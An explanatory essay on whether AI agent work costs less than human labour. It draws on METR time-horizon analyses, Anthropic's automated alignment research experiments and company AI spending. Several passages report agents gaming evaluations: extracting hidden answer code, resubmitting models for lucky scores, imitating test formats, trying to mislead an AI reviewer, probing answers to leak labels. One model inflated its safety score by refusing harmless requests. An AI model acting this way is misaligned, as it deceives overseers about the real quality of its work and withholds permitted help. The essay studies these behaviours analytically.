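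AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) is a podcast interview with a METR researcher, recorded in September 2025. Rein said that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and, with much less confidence, about every four months since 2024. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what this growth cost. If a one-minute task costs $1, a two-minute task $2 and a four-minute task $4, models might one day do a month of human work, but at a higher price than a person would charge.

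Rein answered that METR let agents use up to about 8 million tokens per task, which on the longer tasks cost at most a tenth of a qualified person's pay. He expected this to change, because models were getting better at using extra computation and very long tasks could become expensive.

AI becomes more expensive relative to people if the cost of a task at its time horizon grows faster than the horizon itself. If the horizon triples in a year, an hour's worth of human work costs the same as before when the task cost also triples, and three times as much when the task cost grows ninefold. METR's total spending doesn't show which is growing faster, because METR keeps each agent running until its results stop improving, and sometimes much longer.

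### Ord's lines of constant hourly cost

Ord worked from a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The horizontal axis shows how much money an agent may spend on each task, and the vertical axis shows the time horizon it reaches with that budget. Both axes are logarithmic. Each agent's horizon rises with its budget and then flattens. The line for people is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task.

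On this chart, all points with the same hourly cost lie on the same diagonal line. For example, a one-hour horizon for $10 and an eight-hour horizon for $80 both cost $10 an hour. Ord drew the diagonal that just touches each model's curve. The point where they touch, which he calls the sweet spot, gives the model's lowest hourly cost. Doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon below the sweet spot and less than doubles it above.

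He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The exact figure is arbitrary, as he says, but it roughly marks where each curve flattens. METR's published horizons are closer to this point than to the sweet spot, because METR wants to measure the best a model can do at any price.

| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
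| Software engineer | Any task length | $120 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4, from xAI | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks | $350 |

The rows for GPT-5 show that cost rises much faster than the horizon. A 45-minute horizon at $13 an hour requires about $10 per task. A two-hour horizon at $120 an hour requires $240, which is about 25 times as much money for a horizon less than three times as long. At its full horizon, o3 costs almost three times as much as an engineer and fails half the time.

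Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord took this as evidence that some of the growth in METR's horizons came from spending more on each task. If so, forecasts based on METR's trend would give the date when AI can first do a month-long project, but companies would have to wait longer before AI was worth using for one. That wait would also grow over time.

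Ord was cautious about the cost figures for OpenAI's models, which were much higher than those for the others. METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. A threefold correction would bring o3's $350 down to $117, slightly less than the engineer's cost. It would also weaken the overall link between longer horizons and higher costs, since o3 and GPT-5 had both. A later METR chart, which counted tokens instead of dollars and included more models, showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest, though models with longer horizons still tended to use more tokens.

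Some models in the chart also didn't answer until their budget had almost run out, so their curves jump at the end and it is hard to tell where the plateau starts. Ord compared cost with time horizon rather than release date, so he didn't directly measure a change over time. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a later online discussion of his essays, he called the result "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

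### The case that hourly costs aren't rising

The critic, who thanks Ord for comments on a draft, used METR's records of individual runs. The critic estimated each run's cost ratio by multiplying its number of tokens by the model's price per token and comparing the result with METR's figure for the human cost. The critic then took the median ratio for the tasks that each model had completed and that were about as long as its time horizon.

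For recent leading models, the median ratio was about 0.03, or $3.60 for an hour's worth of work at Ord's wage of $120 an hour. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Total bills had risen, but the critic attributes this to longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Longer tasks can't explain the rising cost of running the best models on science and mathematics tests, because the questions on those tests stayed the same.

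A second calculation tests Ord's suggestion more directly. If horizons had grown mainly because of heavy spending, they should grow more slowly under a strict spending limit. The critic calculated the longest task that each model has at least a 50% chance of completing successfully within a given limit. The strictest limit was 1/32 of the human cost, or $7.50 for a task that would take a $120-an-hour engineer two hours.

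With AI's cost limited to between 1/4 and 1/32 of the human cost, horizons since 2024 doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no limit. At that rate, horizons grow 12- to 16-fold a year while AI's cost stays below a fixed fraction of the human cost. A strict limit made horizons somewhat shorter. The strictest limits also excluded some expensive models, but enough recent ones remained to show the same trend.

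### Dividing a large budget by a short horizon

The two analyses disagree so widely because Ord divides an agent's budget per task by its time horizon. The budget is the most the agent may spend on a task, but the agent often finishes for much less. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length, so successes on very long tasks can also raise it.

Suppose an agent has a $10 budget and a horizon of an hour and a half. Its owner raises the budget to $40, and the agent can now finish some eight-hour tasks it previously had to abandon. These successes shift the whole curve, and the horizon rises to two hours. The agent may spend only $2 on a typical two-hour task, or $1 an hour. Dividing the $40 budget by the two-hour horizon gives $20 an hour, because this calculation combines the cost of the longest tasks with the length of much shorter ones.

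The critic found that this happened with GPT-5. On tasks that take people one to two hours, its successful runs cost a median of $1.29. But to reach a horizon in that range, it needed a budget of more than $10 per task. For a task that takes people an hour and a half, that is the difference between 86 cents and at least $6.67 per hour of human work. Above $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from tasks that take people between four and 16 hours.

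The critic calculated that Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost of successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varied so much between models could easily create or hide a trend. The critic is right that Ord's figures are closer to the budget an agent needs for its hardest tasks than to the price of an ordinary hour of work.

### What failed runs cost

A buyer also pays for failed attempts, which the critic's main figures leave out. At its time horizon, a model fails once for every success, on average. If GPT-5's failures cost $1.29 each, like its successes, the buyer pays $2.58 per success. If each failure uses up a $10 budget, the buyer pays $11.29 per success, more than the $10 that Ord's method would give. The cost per success therefore depends on how soon agents stop when they are failing.

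When the critic included failed runs, the median cost ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but stayed about the same for most other models. This supports the low estimate for most agents, though not for o3, which had the highest costs in Ord's analysis. Medians can also hide a few very expensive runs. If nine runs cost $1 each and a tenth costs $100, the median is $1 but the average is almost $11, and a company's bill depends on the average. The critic reports that averages were also far below Ord's figures, at least for successful runs.

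The critic repeated the analysis at each model's 80% horizon, where most attempts succeed, so leaving out failures matters less. AI still cost less than people, and the ratio didn't rise, although o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive.

### Uncertain prices and easy tasks

METR's data usually give only the total number of tokens for each run. AI companies charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so the critic used the average of the two prices. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the critic took the prices from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models, which charged $6 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. Anthropic itself charged $3 and $15, so the estimate for that model is twice what it would have been at Anthropic's prices. Many companies also give discounts when an agent rereads the same text, as agents do constantly on long tasks.

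Both of these errors make AI look too expensive. Other errors could make it look too cheap, but they would hide a rising trend only if they grew steadily with each generation of models. The critic found the estimates reasonably close to the exact costs METR had recorded for a few runs. METR ran different models in different agent programs, which affects their costs, and the critic couldn't correct for this.

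The human side of the ratio is also uncertain. METR designs its tasks so that someone like a new employee or a freelancer can do them without knowing the project. It thinks its measured times probably overstate how long an expert would need in a normal job. If an employee who knows the project needs only a third of the measured time, a cost ratio of 0.03 becomes 0.09, which is still far below one.

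A bigger problem is that a successful run may not produce work an employer would accept. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program usually scores the result. When METR's researchers judged the whole result instead, the agents did substantially worse. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

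Some models also pass tests by cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Such a run may cost little, but it is worthless to an employer. METR removes detected cheating from its results, and found that Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated those runs.

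### Where the measurements run out

Time horizons are imprecise. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR also says it has no human timings for most of its longer tasks and relies on estimates. If those estimates are systematically too high, so are the time horizons and the human costs in the critic's ratios.

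The uncertainty has grown as models have improved, because few of METR's tasks are still difficult for them. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. In May, when METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

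The horizons in the critic's analysis range from minutes to hours, but a research project can take weeks or months. Horizons are also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, according to METR's January note. A cost ratio of 0.03 at the horizon therefore applies to a much smaller part of some jobs than of others.

For tasks of a few hours, the critic has the better evidence. The critic's analysis uses the cost of individual runs, includes more and newer models, and reaches the same result under several spending limits. But Ord's curves show that pushing a model beyond what it does well gets expensive quickly, and METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun supports this.

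According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each agent in that test could spend up to $10,000. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. By METR's rough estimate, people would have achieved the same speedups for about $3,750 and $2,500, respectively. GPT-5, which completed hour-long tasks for about a dollar, made no real progress.

Agents can therefore do some work cheaply but cannot do other work almost regardless of how much is spent. In a July review of ways to measure AI ability, METR (2026) quotes McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improved mainly by doing more tasks more reliably, and less by doing the same tasks more efficiently.

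### How long a task can be before people are cheaper

Reliability affects the cost of AI work. In 2025 Ord suggested that an agent might have the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its time horizon would then work like a half-life, and its chance of success would be 2^(−T/h), where T is the length of the task and h is the horizon. An agent with a five-hour horizon would succeed on half of five-hour tasks, a quarter of ten-hour tasks and an eighth of fifteen-hour tasks.

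Suppose that an attempt costs c for each hour of human work, and that a person earns w an hour. One attempt at a task of length T costs cT. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, it needs 2^(T/h) attempts on average:

Cost per success = cT × 2^(T/h)

A person costs wT for the same task. The agent is cheaper if cT × 2^(T/h) is less than wT, which means that 2^(T/h) must be less than w/c. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the longest task on which the agent is cheaper:

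T = h × log₂(w/c)

With a cost ratio of 0.03, w/c is 33. Since 2⁵ is 32, the limit is about five horizons. An agent with a five-hour horizon would be cheaper than a person on tasks of up to about 25 hours, even though only about one attempt in 33 would succeed at that length.

The next table changes the horizon and the price separately.

| Time horizon | Cost ratio of one attempt | Longest task on which the agent is cheaper |
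|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.03 | 25 hours |
| 5 hours | 0.015 | 30 hours |
| 5 hours | 0.003 | 42 hours |
| 10 hours | 0.03 | 51 hours |
| 40 hours | 0.03 | 202 hours |

Doubling the horizon doubles the limit, while halving the price adds only one more horizon, or five hours. Doubling the limit through price alone would require a 33-fold fall, which would take three years at Tadepalli's estimate of 1.17 log points a year for software progress. If horizons double every four months, the limit would double that often even at a constant price.

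The calculation assumes that a buyer can recognise a success at no cost. If a person has to spend a tenth of the task's normal time checking each attempt, the limit drops from five horizons to about three. An agent that stopped as soon as it made a fatal mistake would waste less on each failure, which would raise the limit to about seven.

It also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, which METR found is often wrong. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore raise its completion rate on these tasks from about half to about two-thirds. The remaining third would need a better model, no matter how little each attempt cost.

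### When agents fail less as they go

The assumption of a constant failure rate turned out to be too pessimistic about long tasks. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the risk of failure change during a task. In every model he tested, the risk fell as the task went on, so an agent that had got through the first hour was less likely to fail in the next. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that this was probably right and gave up his earlier suggestion.

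Hamilton's formula, called a Weibull distribution, adds a number k that describes how the risk changes. If k is one, the risk is constant. A lower k means that it falls faster:

Chance of success = 2^(−(T/h)ᵏ)

k was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The lower value suggests that people recover from mistakes better than models do and rarely fail once they understand a task. As models improved, their overall risk of failure fell, but their k hardly changed.

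With this formula, the longest task an agent can do more cheaply than a human becomes h × (log₂(w/c))^(1/k). If k is 0.6 and the cost ratio is 0.03, this limit is about 15 times the horizon instead of five times. An agent with a five-hour horizon could be cheaper on tasks of up to 75 hours. Halving the price would raise the limit by about a third, while doubling the horizon would still double it.

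Neither limit is well established. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, and each fits better for seven of 14 models. The curves are very similar near the 50% horizon, where there are many results, but differ greatly for very short and very long tasks. Hamilton warns that there isn't enough data on long tasks to choose between the curves.

The difference matters most for tasks much longer than an agent's horizon. The next table applies both formulas to a project that takes a person a month, or 167 working hours. It assumes that each attempt costs 3% of the person's pay, that retries are independent and that detecting failures costs nothing.

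| Agent's time horizon | Cost ratio with a constant risk of failure | Cost ratio with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 340 million | 8.9 |
| 10 hours | 3,200 | 1.3 |
| 20 hours | 9.8 | 0.36 |
| 40 hours | 0.54 | 0.15 |

In the last column, raising the horizon from five to ten hours has the same effect as a sevenfold fall in price. The benefit of doubling the horizon shrinks as the horizon approaches the length of the project, and going from 20 to 40 hours has the same effect as only a 2.3-fold fall in price.

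The price of a single attempt, relative to a person's pay, is the same in every row, so the cost of the project changes only with the number of attempts the agent needs. When the horizon doubles from ten to 20 hours, the cost falls from 30% above a person's pay to about a third of it. With a constant risk of failure, the cost falls from almost ten times a person's pay to about half of it when the horizon doubles from 20 to 40 hours. If horizons keep doubling every four months, AI could go from more expensive than people to much cheaper on month-long projects within a few months, even if the price of a token never falls.

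## Anthropic's automated researchers and their cost per hour

Anthropic has published prices for real research that AI agents carried out over several days, unlike the hypothetical month-long project in that calculation. In two experiments in 2026, copies of Claude did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They proposed methods, wrote code, trained models and used the results to decide what to try next. An hour of their work cost about $22 in April and $4 in August, far less than an hour of a researcher's time. However, the two figures cover different expenses, and results can still be expensive when the hourly price is low.

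### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In the April experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, 2026) used a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researcher's job is to find a training method that makes the stronger model better than the weak one. In the main test, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

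Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. A score of zero means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of one means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, recovering 23% of the gap means an accuracy of 64.6%, and recovering 97% means 79.4%.

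Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion, and they shared their findings and code. They reached 97% after 800 combined hours, at a total cost of about $18,000.

One of their unusual methods recovered 75% of the gap by training only on the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal grouping of similar examples.

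According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the $18,000 covers the tokens the agents used, which are the equivalent of their wages, and the cost of training models in their experiments. It doesn't include the pay of the people who built the datasets, wrote the starting code and tried to close loopholes in the scoring. If two researchers on $500,000 a year had spent a month on this, their pay would have added $83,000 and raised the cost to $127 per agent-hour. Later experiments could reuse much of that work, which would lower its cost per agent-hour.

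The agents' best method also worked on two other kinds of problem, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the programming results worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's own judgements too crudely for the method to work. They tested only one method, so others might have done better, but the $18,000 hadn't yet bought an improvement Anthropic could use in its products.

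### What two researchers' week costs

Wen and colleagues don't say what the two researchers' week cost, but Anthropic's pay rates suggest a plausible range. Anthropic pays the research fellows it trains $3,850 for a 40-hour week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. For permanent staff, it advertises the job *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* at $350,000 to $500,000 a year, plus equity and benefits. In the August experiment, Anthropic paid outside researchers $150 an hour.

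The human researchers also needed chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, at $2.35 an hour in March on a one-year contract. At that price, a fellow's computing allowance would rent about nine H100s around the clock. The table assumes that each researcher worked 40 hours and used the full allowance, for a total of $6,900 in computing for the two of them. The last row assumes that equity and benefits double a $500,000 salary.

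| Pay per person | Two people's week, with chips | Cost ratio per hour | Ratio of total bills | Cost ratio per point of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,850 a week | $14,600 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| $150 an hour | $18,900 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| $500,000 a year | $26,200 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| $1 million a year | $45,400 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The agents cost about a tenth as much per hour as the human researchers but worked ten times as many hours, so the total costs are similar. In the first row, the agents' total is 20% higher. If the human researchers used almost no computing, the agents' total is 2.3 times as high as theirs.

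The agents achieved much more for that money. The last column divides each bill by the percentage points gained, which were 23 for the people and 74 for the agents. The agents' figure counts only what they added, because they started from the people's code. This measure is crude, since the last few points may be much harder to gain than the first few.

A better comparison would be with the cost of people reaching 97%, but nobody tried. At these rates, $18,000 would pay for three to nine more days of the pair's time. The agents were cheaper unless two people could have closed nearly all of the remaining gap in that time. That seems unlikely, since the pair recovered 23% in the first week, although they spent it tuning existing methods and might have done better by inventing new ones.

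### Ten alignment failures at $4 an hour

The August experiment covered more problems and more people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models that anyone can download. The misbehaviour included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training).

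Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and train the model for about half an hour on one H200, a newer chip than the H100. A separate program then tested the model on three to five sets of questions and rejected methods that made it clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

A method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed. The program combined the tests so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve results on even one of them. The best method for each problem closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

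For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. They had worked in the field for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each method. Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested the methods, but the researchers couldn't see the results and revise their work. The agents tried about 160 methods per problem and saw a score after each one.

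Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. However, the human figure is an average over six people's ideas, while the agents' figure is an average of the best methods from several runs. Anthropic says Claude's best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

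Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, which is a ratio of 0.03. The $4 covers only inference, not the chips used to train and test the models. Chen and colleagues don't say whether it includes the other AI agents in the experiment, which surveyed earlier research, checked the code and graded answers.

GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, lists the H200 at $2.60 an hour. If each agent uses one continuously, an hour of its work costs $6.60, including $4 for inference. Larger models need far more computing power. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues gave each of 12 agents eight H100s for a week to improve models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. At SemiAnalysis's price, eight H100s cost $18.80 an hour, so an agent-hour would cost about $23 if inference stayed at $4. That is close to the April figure, which also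 included the cost of experiments.

A person doing the same experiments would need the same chips, so the next table adds them to both sides.

| Chips for each researcher | AI, per hour | Person, per hour | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $4 | $150 | 0.03 |
| One H200 | $6.60 | $153 | 0.04 |
| Eight H100s | $23 | $169 | 0.14 |
| 100 H100s | $239 | $385 | 0.62 |

As the experiments get larger, the ratio approaches one, because the chips cost the same whoever uses them. At 100 chips, even free inference would lower the ratio only to 0.61.

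### The price of beating the best human idea

On four of the seven problems, at least one human idea scored above zero without clearly damaging the model's other abilities. The agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best of those ideas. Five agents working for 8.6 hours do 43 hours of work in total, which costs about $280 with one H200 per agent.

A human idea cost up to $1,200, so the ratio of AI cost to human cost for beating one idea is about 0.24. But nobody knew in advance which idea would be best, and Anthropic bought more than four per problem on average, for a total of up to $5,100. Against that total, the ratio is 0.06.

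Anthropic also couldn't have known when to stop the agents without human ideas to compare their results with. A full 48-hour run costs about $1,600, which is 1.3 times the price of one human idea and about 0.3 times the price of all the human ideas for a problem. The cost ratio for the same experiment therefore ranges from 0.03 to 1.3, depending on whether the comparison uses the cost per hour, the cost of finding the first method that beats the people, or the cost of the whole search.

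People would probably have done better if they could have tested and revised their ideas. But $280 pays for less than two hours of a researcher's time, so revision would have had to help very quickly for people to be as cheap as the agents. The agents' scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, and the highest is usually partly luck.

Running agents for longer doesn't always produce more progress, even when their hourly cost is low. In the week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found the winning method 80 hours before the end. They submitted 112 more models after that, and none beat it. At $23 per agent-hour, the agents' work over those 80 hours cost about $22,000.

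### Cheating and the cost of checking

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted essentially the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated the test format, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. Some agents did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem, and it did not win.

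The April agents had found more inventive tricks. Some changed their answer to only one test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On programming problems, where the strong model was supposed to judge whether code was correct, some ran the code. Anthropic disqualified these results, and Wen and colleagues say none of them had predicted the tricks.

Discarding the 2.4% of attempts that involved cheating adds almost nothing to the cost of a result, but finding them could add a lot. If a person paid $150 an hour spent one day checking each of the ten winning methods, the checks would cost $12,000, compared with at most $9,600 for the inference in all ten searches. Checking each of the 1,601 methods for an hour would cost about $240,000.

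Anthropic instead had Claude read the transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. This is much cheaper, but it works only if agents that cheat reveal it in what they write. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating this time and warns that the method may not work on future models.

People don't necessarily have to check everything in such detail. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent coming up with them. They expect checking to get harder if agents are trained only to raise a score, because the resulting methods could be hard for people to follow.

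### Research without an automatic score

In both experiments, an hour of AI research cost far less than an hour of human research, and under most of the assumptions above, the results cost less too. AI therefore costs less than human wages for at least some research that a program can score. The experiments provide much less evidence about the cost of choosing research problems or judging work that has no score, because people did both jobs in advance.

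Anthropic chose the April problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single objective measure of success. In August, people decided which failures to study, reviewed sample questions and answers for each test, and set the limits on side effects. These decisions affected the results. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve resistance to hidden malicious instructions using only one test, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. Of two other tests of the same problem, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

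The limits on side effects also mattered. In the run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission scored more than twice as high as the winner, partly by refusing harmless requests more often, which the rules didn't allow. Somebody had to foresee that a model can look safer by being less helpful, and write the rule before the search began.

One result suggests that agents need little guidance once they have a score to improve. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. But people had chosen the problems and tests for both groups, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents could choose them as well as people do.

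Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding whether all the evidence taken together shows that a new model is safe. AI could produce a convincing but wrong answer without intending to deceive. In most fields, later experiments or real-world failures expose such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on that. If nobody can tell whether an answer is acceptable, the cost of an acceptable answer is unknown, even if the AI costs very little per hour.

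Anthropic suggested in April that running many cheap experiments might partly make up for weaker judgement. This works only where there is a way to identify the successes, as with the repeated attempts in Davidson's framework. Anthropic also hopes that better ways of training strong models with weak teachers will produce AI that can judge fuzzier work, which would let agents do more research unaided.

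In a later part of the August experiment, which was closer to real development work, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a better result on a production model than the April method achieved. But the August test still relied on an automatic score and covered only ten kinds of failure, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many more.

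Cheap agents reduce the cost of research more when more of the work can be scored reliably. Suppose a project costs $100,000 in human labour and agents can do 30% of it at a tenth of the human cost. The total falls to $73,000. If the agents' price then drops by another factor of ten, the total falls only to $70,300. If their price stays the same but they can do 60% of the work, the total falls to $46,000.

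## Companies whose AI bills exceed their payrolls

While Anthropic was buying AI research for a few dollars an hour, other companies reported spending more on AI than on staff. Both can be true because a company's AI bill depends on how much work it buys as well as the price per unit.

### The 2026 bills

The most widely quoted remark came from Bryan Catanzaro, vice president of applied deep learning at the chip maker Nvidia. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), he said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Fortune (2026) cited this as a sign that AI costs companies more than their employees do. But Catanzaro didn't say how much of the computing was inference, the only part of such a bill that a company might pay instead of salaries.

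Bratton (2026), in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*, reported that Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget within a few months. Uber therefore spent more than it had planned, not more than it paid its engineers. Orosa, in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over*, puts heavy users' spending at $2,000 a month. If every Uber engineer had spent that much, the bill would have been $24,000 per engineer a year. Tunguz (2026), in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, puts the full cost of a senior software engineer at $224,000 a year, about nine times as much.

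Some individuals and small companies spend more on AI than on pay. Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, told The New York Times, "I probably spend more than my salary on Claude" (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). The start-up Swan AI had a bill of $113,000 in one month for a team of four, or about $28,000 per person (Ashford, 2026, *What Happens When AI Costs More Than Workers?*). At Meta, the heaviest user of Claude could have spent over $1 million in a month, although this figure was calculated from token counts, not taken from an actual bill (Tech Brew, 2026).

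Companies whose AI bills exceed their payrolls are far from typical. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reports that the median software company spends $137 per engineer a year on AI, while the top 1% spend $89,000. Such companies may become more common. *Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone* (Hale, 2026) reports a forecast that AI coding costs will overtake developers' salaries by 2028.

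### Price times quantity

An engineer who costs $224,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $112 an hour. Suppose AI agents can do an hour's worth of that engineer's work for $11.20, a cost ratio of 0.1. If the engineer runs enough agents to get 20 hours' worth of work done every hour, the AI bill is $224 an hour, twice the engineer's cost. Hiring people to do the same work would cost $2,240 an hour.

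A company's AI bill can also be smaller than its payroll when AI work costs more than human work. If AI work costs twice as much, and the company buys three minutes' worth for every hour its engineers work, its AI bill is 10% of its payroll.

Bills often grow because AI work is getting cheaper. The consultancy Bain found that the price of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while companies' use of them grew by 450% (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). At half the price and 5.5 times the quantity, a bill is 2.75 times as large. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption was rising fast even though steam engines had become more efficient.

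Price wasn't the only cause, because companies were also upgrading to better AI tools. But if AI labs respond similarly to falling prices, their AI workforces could grow much faster than prices fall. The lab with a fixed budget of $100 million only doubled its AI workforce when the price halved. Buying 5.5 times as much at the halved price would cost $275 million.

A bill can also stay flat while use grows. In August, Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reported that Uber's AI agents were handling 9.4 times as many requests a week as in February, while total AI spending had been stable since April. The cost per thousand requests to the same model had fallen almost 34% from its April peak. Uber sent small tasks to cheaper models, limited the length of sessions and showed engineers the cost of each session.

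A large bill doesn't prove that AI work is cheap, either. Uber had ranked its engineers on leaderboards by how much AI they used, which rewarded them for using tokens whether or not the results were useful. In May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect such usage figures to more useful features for customers. To calculate a cost ratio, we would need to know how much acceptable work the money bought, and none of these reports includes that.

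### GitHub's rewrite of Copilot

Two large software projects come closer to providing the missing information. In the first, GitHub rewrote the program that runs the agents in Copilot, its AI coding assistant. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the move to the programming language Rust, which took 800,000 lines of code. Agents wrote most of that code in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in tokens, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026).

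GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the code that lets other programs use the new version. By his own count, Toub spent about three weeks on the project (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). He estimated that it would have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two before agents" (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

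Calculating a cost ratio therefore requires guessing the team's size, the project's length and the time Toub's colleagues spent. The next table uses three sets of guesses, with Tunguz's $224,000 a year for everyone except Toub. Toub's three weeks cost $13,000 at that rate, or $29,000 at $500,000 a year. The last column assumes he spent all 14.5 weeks on the project and costs $1 million a year.

| | Favourable to AI | Middle | Unfavourable to AI |
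|---|---|---|---|
| Team without agents | 8 people, 2 years | 5 people, 18 months | 3 people, 1 year |
| Cost of that team | $3.6 million | $1.7 million | $670,000 |
| Tokens | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Toub's time | $13,000 | $29,000 | $279,000 |
| Colleagues' time | None | $112,000 (6 months) | $224,000 (1 year) |
| Total with agents | $133,000 | $261,000 | $623,000 |
| Cost ratio | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.93 |

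The rewrite was probably several times cheaper with agents than without them, but it might have cost almost as much. Most of this uncertainty comes from Toub's estimate of how long a team would have needed, which nobody can test, and little comes from the price of tokens. Toub also works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

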